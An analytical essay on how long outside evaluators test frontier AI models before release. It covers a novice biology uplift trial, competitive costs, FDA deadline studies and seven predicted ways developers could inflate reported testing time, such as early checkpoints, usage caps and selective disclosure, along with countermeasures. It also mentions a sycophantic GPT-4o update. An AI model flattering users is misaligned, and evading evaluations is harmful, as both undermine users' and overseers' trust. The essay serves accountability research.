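Trials with human participants are the clearest case of testing that automation can't shorten. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work that could be misused. The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

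The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone received safety training and four hours of practice with AI models, then worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included useless ones. The people judging success did not know which group each participant was in.

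Only four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks, a difference far too small to mean anything. On growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner. When the researchers combined all the tasks in one statistical model, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

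Question sets had suggested a more dramatic result, because leading models already beat experts on several of them. Hong and colleagues conclude that such benchmarks are a poor guide to what happens in the laboratory. In this case, the slow test was more reassuring than the fast ones. Longer testing can ease concerns about a model as well as confirm them, and a developer with only quick tests may restrict a model more than necessary.

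Little of this trial could have been sped up, because cells take days to grow and one task required participants to keep them healthy through three rounds of growth. Participants' opinions also changed between the second week and the eighth. Those with AI came to think that it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. A two-week trial would have recorded only the earlier opinions.

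The laboratory work lasted 57 days, about twice the longest access window of any named evaluator in the table. The paper appeared on 18 February 2026, 180 days after the last session. In the meantime, OpenAI had released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 and two versions of Opus. A developer that waited for such a trial before each launch would release about one model a year.

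More participants would have helped, though at great expense. By the usual formula, an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the internet group's 6.6 percent completion rate requires about 320 people in each group. That is four times as many as took part, and all of them would need bench space and supervision.

Developers can deal with a lack of testing time by assuming the worst. As a precaution, OpenAI treats Astra as High risk in biology based on quick tests, and says laboratory trials may eventually change this rating. A cautious rating is a fair substitute for longer testing as long as the developer has safeguards that match it. It doesn't work for a danger nobody has thought of, and the developer gives up a lot by using it when the next level up would mean not releasing the model at all.

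### What twenty working days would cost

Twenty working days is four weeks, a long time in this market. Epoch AI has found that a model with the top capability score holds that position for a median of about seven weeks. If a developer delayed a typical leading model by 28 days and its rivals kept to their schedules, the model would lead for 21 days instead of 49, a loss of 57 percent. A model that would otherwise have led for less than four weeks might never lead at all.

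That calculation assumes all four weeks are extra, which is rarely true. UK AISI started testing Claude Opus 4.5 at least 11 days before its launch, so a 28-day testing period would have added at most 17 days, or about a third of a typical lead. It would have added 21 days for Sonnet 4.5 and none for GPT-5, since METR already had access to GPT-5 28 days before the launch.

A developer can also lengthen testing by starting it earlier, which leaves the launch date unchanged. The drawbacks are mainly the extra staff time and the risk that the tested version differs from the released one. Longer testing causes developers to lose their lead only if they wait until a model is finished before handing it to testers, which is largely a scheduling choice.

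How much a company loses by waiting also depends on its rivals. If every leading developer waited four weeks, each model would appear four weeks later and hold its lead for as long as before. A company that waits alone bears nearly the whole loss. This is a good argument for a common rule, but it also makes short testing windows weaker evidence about any one company's culture, since managers who care deeply about safety might still refuse to give up more than half of their lead when nobody else does.

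However, the company's own staff can still use the model during the lost weeks, including to build the next one. Time at the top of a ranking is also only a rough guide to sales, because many customers don't switch models every seven weeks.

### Drug reviews near a deadline

AI is too new for anyone to check whether hurried testing leads to more harm. The table has only 16 releases, few of them have caused a documented accident, and nobody has tracked the outcomes systematically. American drug regulation has a longer record. Since 1992 drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency has worked to deadlines, such as deciding on 90 percent of new drug applications within ten months.

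Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a label, or left the market for safety reasons. They initially reported such problems for 14 percent of the near-deadline drugs and 3 percent of the others.

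The FDA found errors in the data from Carpenter's team. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted that the team had missed "four or five" black box warnings, but said that the FDA's own records had also missed many. In the corrected figures, which cover approvals from 1993 to 2005, 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs had severe problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. Near-deadline drugs were therefore three times as likely as the others to have a problem, down from almost five times before the correction.

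These percentages represent about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few missing warnings were enough to change the result noticeably. Taken at face value, the corrected gap of 10 percentage points has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 18 points, so a real difference is likely but its size is very uncertain.

*The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, a 2012 follow-up by Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, found that deadlines cause decisions to pile up just before the due date. But *Time Enough for Safety*, by Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, argued that the 2012 analysis contained clear data errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. After cleaning the data and including more of these factors, it found that the link between time limits and later safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant". Nardinelli was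 an FDA economist defending his agency, and he had also written in reply to the 2008 study, but that doesn't make him wrong.

Another possible explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review. If reviewers hesitate over a drug because its trial data look worrying, they will tend to reach the deadline undecided, and the drug would be riskier whatever the schedule. A study of AI releases would have the same problem, because developers may give evaluators more time with models they already fear. Long testing could then be correlated with more accidents without causing them.

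The drug studies bear more on fixed dates than on short tests. A ten-month review is long by any standard in the table, but reviewers are suspected of approving doubtful drugs in its last weeks because time is running out. The closest parallel in AI is a launch date that managers set before the results are in. An AI developer sets its own deadline and can move it without anyone's permission, which should make the pressure easier to resist. The drug evidence is too disputed to support more than a suggestion that anyone watching a company record whether the launch date was already public or fixed when the tests began, along with the number of days.

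### How far a halved window should move a reader

Bayes' rule can combine these considerations, as this example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a company's safety culture is eroding, then learns that an evaluator's testing time has halved since the last release.

The strength of a halving in testing time as evidence of an eroding culture depends on how much more likely it is at an eroding company than at a healthy one. Testing time fell by between a third and a half from GPT-5 to Codex-Max, and UK AISI's working days halved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Both declines have plausible innocent explanations, so halvings can't be very rare at healthy companies. Suppose the chance of a halving is 50 percent at an eroding company and 25 percent at a healthy one. A reader who initially put the probability of erosion at 30 percent would then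 raise it to (0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.25), or about 46 percent.

Now suppose the evaluator also says it did not have enough time to reach a conclusion. This is only partly new evidence, since evaluators given half the time will often complain. If, after a halving, the complaint is 1.5 times as likely at an eroding company as at a healthy one, the estimate rises to about 56 percent. If the evaluator instead reports covering more dangers than last time, and that report is half as likely at an eroding company as at a healthy one, the estimate drops back to 30 percent.

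The starting estimate also matters. A reader who began at 10 percent would reach only 18 percent after the halving, and a reader who thought halvings were equally common at both kinds of company should not change the estimate.

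## How the measure could be gamed

The Bayes example assumes that the recorded testing time is reliable. That assumption is less safe once journalists, customers or regulators judge companies by the number of days, because developers then have a reason to make the number look good.

The economist Charles Goodhart described this problem when writing about British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his original wording, in which a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The regularity can be real, but *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that it depends on the institutions in place when the data were collected. If careful companies have tended to allow more testing time, they did so when the number brought them little reward. Once long testing times are rewarded,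 careless companies will want to report them too.

Campbell's law, named after the psychologist Donald Campbell, also covers damage to the activity being measured. Campbell wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it comes under "corruption pressures" and the more it tends to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, police departments under pressure to solve a high share of crimes could improve their figures by recording complaints only after solving the crimes.

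A developer can game a published day count because it chooses when access starts and when the model launches, and usually nobody audits either date. Extending access by a day also costs much less than another day of expert work.

Nobody has publicly shown that any AI developer has gamed its testing time. Developers have had little reason to, since neither the main laws nor the European Code sets a firm minimum. The methods below are therefore predictions based on developers' incentives. Each would leave traces that could also have innocent explanations.

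### Seven ways to lengthen the count

A developer could lengthen the access window, and perhaps the active testing time, by giving evaluators an early, weaker checkpoint. Evaluators would get no more time with the released version. This usually shows up as a word such as "early" or "near-final" in the system card or the evaluator's report. For example, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window in March 2026. Readers who see such wording should check when, or whether, the evaluator got the final version.

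Low usage limits lengthen the active testing time. With a cap of 750 runs a day, Apollo Research's 30,000 runs on GPT-6 Astra would have taken 40 days instead of three, and OpenAI could have reported more than a month of outside testing. Charnock and colleagues warn that the usage limits on public versions of a model may prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. Withholding information has a similar effect, because evaluators spend days working out which tools and formats work with the model. Signs of either tactic would include few attempts per task, unanswered questions and unfinished tests.

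Counting calendar days instead of working days makes every testing period look longer, by 40 percent over whole weeks and sometimes by more over shorter periods. SecureBio had Astra for "4 business days (6 calendar days)", according to a disclosure quoted by NPR. Holidays widen the gap. Not counting the first day, the period from Friday 18 December 2026 to Monday 4 January 2027 has 17 calendar days but only 9 working days, because Christmas Day and New Year's Day both fall on weekdays. The sign of this practice is a number of "days" with no start date.

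A developer can make testing look longer by calling a launch a preview, because the count then runs until the official launch. This lengthens the access window and the internal testing period, and the final-version time if the model doesn't change after the preview. Google's experimental Gemini 2.5 Pro was public for 84 days before general availability. News stories and users' posts from before the official launch can show that a model was already public. But some previews are small, and AI Futures Notes doesn't count a release to a limited number of partners as public. Anyone compiling testing times should choose a rule for previews before seeing how it changes the results.

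A developer could also postpone the launch while its staff use the model. This lengthens the access window and internal testing period, which looks cautious, although the model is already in use on the company's systems. The delay can be detected from the date of first internal use or a report of an incident involving an unreleased model. METR's March test of Mythos Preview, for example, took place before Anthropic's partners got the model but after staff had started using it widely.

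A developer can raise its average access window or active testing time by classing a briefly tested new model as a minor update, which removes it from the series. If three releases had 30, 20 and 4 days of testing, the average is 18 days. If the developer calls the third one an update, the average rises to 25. The developer might also credit the update with its predecessor's testing time. Calling a model an update may have other benefits, since the European Code lets a model that qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" skip outside testing. One sign of gaming would be a new version that scores much higher on benchmarks but has no system card of its own.

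Finally, a developer could publish its long testing times and omit the short ones. This would inflate the same averages without changing how it tests. The sign would be a system card that names evaluators but doesn't say how long they had. In its card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI named five outside organisations and gave a duration for only one, METR. That may have been an oversight, but a company hiding short tests could publish a similar card.

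### One model, 10 days and 40 days

A developer and an evaluator can give very different figures without either making a false statement. The dates in this example are invented.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 4 March | The evaluator gets an early checkpoint |
| Monday 8 to Wednesday 10 March | The evaluator tests it for 3 working days |
| 11 to 30 March | The developer retrains the model while the evaluator waits |
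| Wednesday 31 March | The developer fixes the final version and shares it |
| Thursday 1 to Friday 9 April | The evaluator tests the final version for 7 working days |
| Tuesday 13 April | The developer releases the model |

The developer reports that outside experts had access for 40 days before release, from 4 March to 13 April. The evaluator, describing the same tests, reports that it tested the model for 10 days. Neither mentions the seven working days of testing on the version released to the public, which is probably the most useful figure.

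The developer can report 60 days next time by sharing an even earlier checkpoint 20 days sooner and changing nothing else. If the next model has the same schedule as the first, a journalist who compares the developer's figure of 40 days for the first model with the evaluator's figure of 10 days for the second will wrongly report that testing time fell by 75 percent.

### What happened in English hospitals

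Time targets have a longer history in health care. In the early 2000s, the British government gave each English health service organisation, or trust, a public star rating that depended heavily on a few key targets. Managers of trusts that did badly were more likely to lose their jobs. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) compared the reported results with evidence from inspectors and auditors.

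| Target | Reported improvement | Evidence of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients spend no more than four hours in the department | The share staying longer fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent in spring 2004 | Some patients had to wait in ambulances outside until the hospital was confident of meeting the target |
| Ambulances reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Some trusts managed only 40 percent in 1999–2000, but the worst managed nearly 70 percent in 2002–03 | A third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to under eight minutes |
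| By March 2003, nobody waits over 12 months for planned admission | Almost nobody in England did | Auditors found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at 3 of 41 trusts |

Much of the improvement was probably real. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, and their reported waits did not generally improve. In March 2003, between 10 and 22 percent of patients on their waiting lists had waited more than a year. In English surveys, the share of emergency patients who said they had spent less than four hours in the department rose from 69 to 77 percent in two years. But the official figure for the second of those years was 96 percent, so hospitals reported much better performance than their patients did.

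Bevan and Hood concluded that nobody knew how much of the improvement was genuine, or how much came at the expense of care the targets didn't cover. But Nicholas Timmins, in a passage quoted by the LSE, Bevan's university, wrote that there was "no doubt" the targets had worked by making managers concentrate on waiting times.

The hospitals wanted to report short times and an AI developer would want to report long ones, but some of the tricks are similar. It was unclear when timing started for an ambulance call. The share of emergency calls that trusts classed as life-threatening ranged from under 10 to over 50 percent, and a developer could similarly choose which of its models count as new.

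Response times at some trusts also bunched just under eight minutes. If twenty business days became a firm rule for AI testing, access windows would probably bunch at twenty, even for models that need forty days of testing. METR's access window for GPT-5 was exactly twenty weekdays, but one case is weak evidence, and the Code came out only in the month METR's access began.

The targets also harmed care that they did not cover. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, and 25 patients lost their vision over two years. An AI developer might similarly give outside evaluators their full twenty days but cut its own red-teaming to free up staff to support them.

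Later research also found mixed results. *Why are there long waits at English emergency departments?* reports that long waits fell significantly after the four-hour target was introduced. Hospitals had to meet the target for 98 percent of patients until 2010, when the requirement dropped to 95 percent. The study reports that hospitals nationally had not met even this lower requirement since July 2015. Attendances had been rising steadily, so the target could not keep waits down indefinitely.

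Critics cited in *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* object that an emergency care target is merely a process measure and does little to improve care. Testing time is also a process measure, since it counts days rather than the dangers testers find. *Games People Play*, a commentary on a similar target in New Zealand, distinguishes the length of a hospital visit from the wait to see someone. Similarly, the time testers have access to a model differs from the time they spend actively testing it.

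### Which countermeasures would help

The simplest countermeasure is for evaluators to publish their own dates. SecureBio came close to doing this under the AEF-1 standard. It disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing for Astra, that SecureBio had reduced the scope of its assessment, and that it got four days. OpenAI's system card gave no dates for these tests. If evaluators also named the checkpoints they tested, their disclosures would expose early starts, calendar-day counting and selective reporting. They would not show when a company's staff began using the model, because evaluators often don't know.

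Under annawang's proposal, the developer sends an auditor a hash of each checkpoint. This would mainly guard against a developer giving evaluators an early checkpoint instead of the version it releases. If the evaluator also recorded the hash of the version it tested, the auditor could check whether the two versions were the same. A mismatch wouldn't show how much the model had changed.

The hash of a model's weights also leaves out the tools, settings and usage limits in a test. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary from October 2026, proposes that every evaluation leave a "receipt", which it compares to the records software teams keep of which version ran, in what configuration, and who approved it. The commentary is mainly concerned with evaluators that discover months later that they set up a test wrongly. But a receipt that included the usage limits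 and number of runs would also show whether a low usage cap had lengthened the testing window.

Several measures reported together are harder to game than one. In the invented example, the access window is 40 days, the final-version time is 13 days, and the evaluator tested for 10 working days, 7 of them on the final version. If the developer shared an early checkpoint sooner, only the access window would get longer.

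Bevan and Hood cite an economic model in which leaving important parts of the work unmeasured causes serious distortion, whether the measures used are few and good or many and poor. They also borrow a distinction between "dials", which can be read directly, and "tin openers", which only prompt further investigation. Testing time is better used as a tin opener.

Unannounced checks would catch the most kinds of gaming. Bevan and Hood recommend making the procedure public but keeping the timing uncertain, as with speed cameras that may or may not be on. When English auditors checked 41 trusts, they found deliberate misreporting at three and reporting errors at 19. An auditor of AI developers could pick a past release at random and inspect the access logs, which should show the first login, the number of queries each day and any usage limit. Logs of internal use would show when staff started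 working with the model. Auditors would need a right to see these logs that the developer couldn't withdraw.

In-person checks can also reveal information missing from the logs. Bevan and Hood cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors got a useful tip from staff on almost every visit. OpenAI limits whom Apollo Research may speak to freely, which makes such tips less likely.

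Evaluators can also say whether they had enough time. This is hard to game by moving dates, because their answer would also reflect low usage limits or a late final version, both of which reduce what they can finish. But evaluators could almost always use more time, so it would be more informative to ask which tests they would have run with twenty business days but didn't. Asking only about planned tests they didn't finish could miss a case like SecureBio's, because an evaluator may have already cut its plan to fit the available time.

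### Evaluators' dependence on access

These statements are useful only if evaluators are willing to complain in public about companies whose next model they hope to test. METR has disclosed that its work with non-public models and its free computing power give it an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies". Apart from the computing power, it takes no payment from these companies or their employees. Some of METR's staff and collaborators have close personal relationships with AI company staff, which is hard to avoid in a field of a few dozen organisations.

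Some evaluators have business ties too. Anthropic announced an embedded evaluation partnership with the consulting firm Accenture in September 2026, and Accenture also helps promote Anthropic's tools to businesses. thezvi relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

The terms of access can also limit what evaluators publish. Apollo cannot publish information from its conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. A similar clause for testing dates would at least let evaluators tell readers that the developer had declined to confirm them.

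Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI recently fired, said he saw outside auditors negotiating over "small improvements to access and scope". OpenAI said it fired the three for improperly sharing information while working with outsiders. Balesni may hold a grudge over his firing, but the published terms fit his account.

An evaluator that publicly complains about having too little time risks losing its access, so its silence is weak evidence that it had enough. For the same reason, a complaint is more credible than praise. Daniel Kokotajlo told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Developers would then need to have an evaluator, although they might still choose a friendly one.

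### When a longer wait does harm

Manheim and Garrabrant describe how people can push a measure so far that improving it further becomes useless or harmful. For example, a fixed testing period does harm when the new version is safer than the one in use. A period of twenty business days would leave users with the faulty version for another four weeks. OpenAI could undo its sycophantic GPT-4o update in about a day because it had an older version to restore. If every earlier version had shared the fault, OpenAI would have had to retrain the model, and a fixed testing period would then have delayed the retrained model's release.

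Exempting repairs from the wait would avoid delaying them, but it would give developers an incentive to describe new models as repairs. A narrower exemption could let a developer release a repaired version without the full wait if it published what had changed, repeated the automated tests before release and completed the slower tests afterwards. The release would still appear in the record with its short testing time and the reason for it.

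AI Futures Notes points out that if staff keep using a new model during the wait, the delay also leaves outside safety researchers and people defending against attacks with tools weaker than the company's. It would prefer that companies release models nearly able to automate AI research to the public before using them for that research. It accepts that an earlier release would help competitors speed up their own AI research, and calls this plausibly the biggest drawback.
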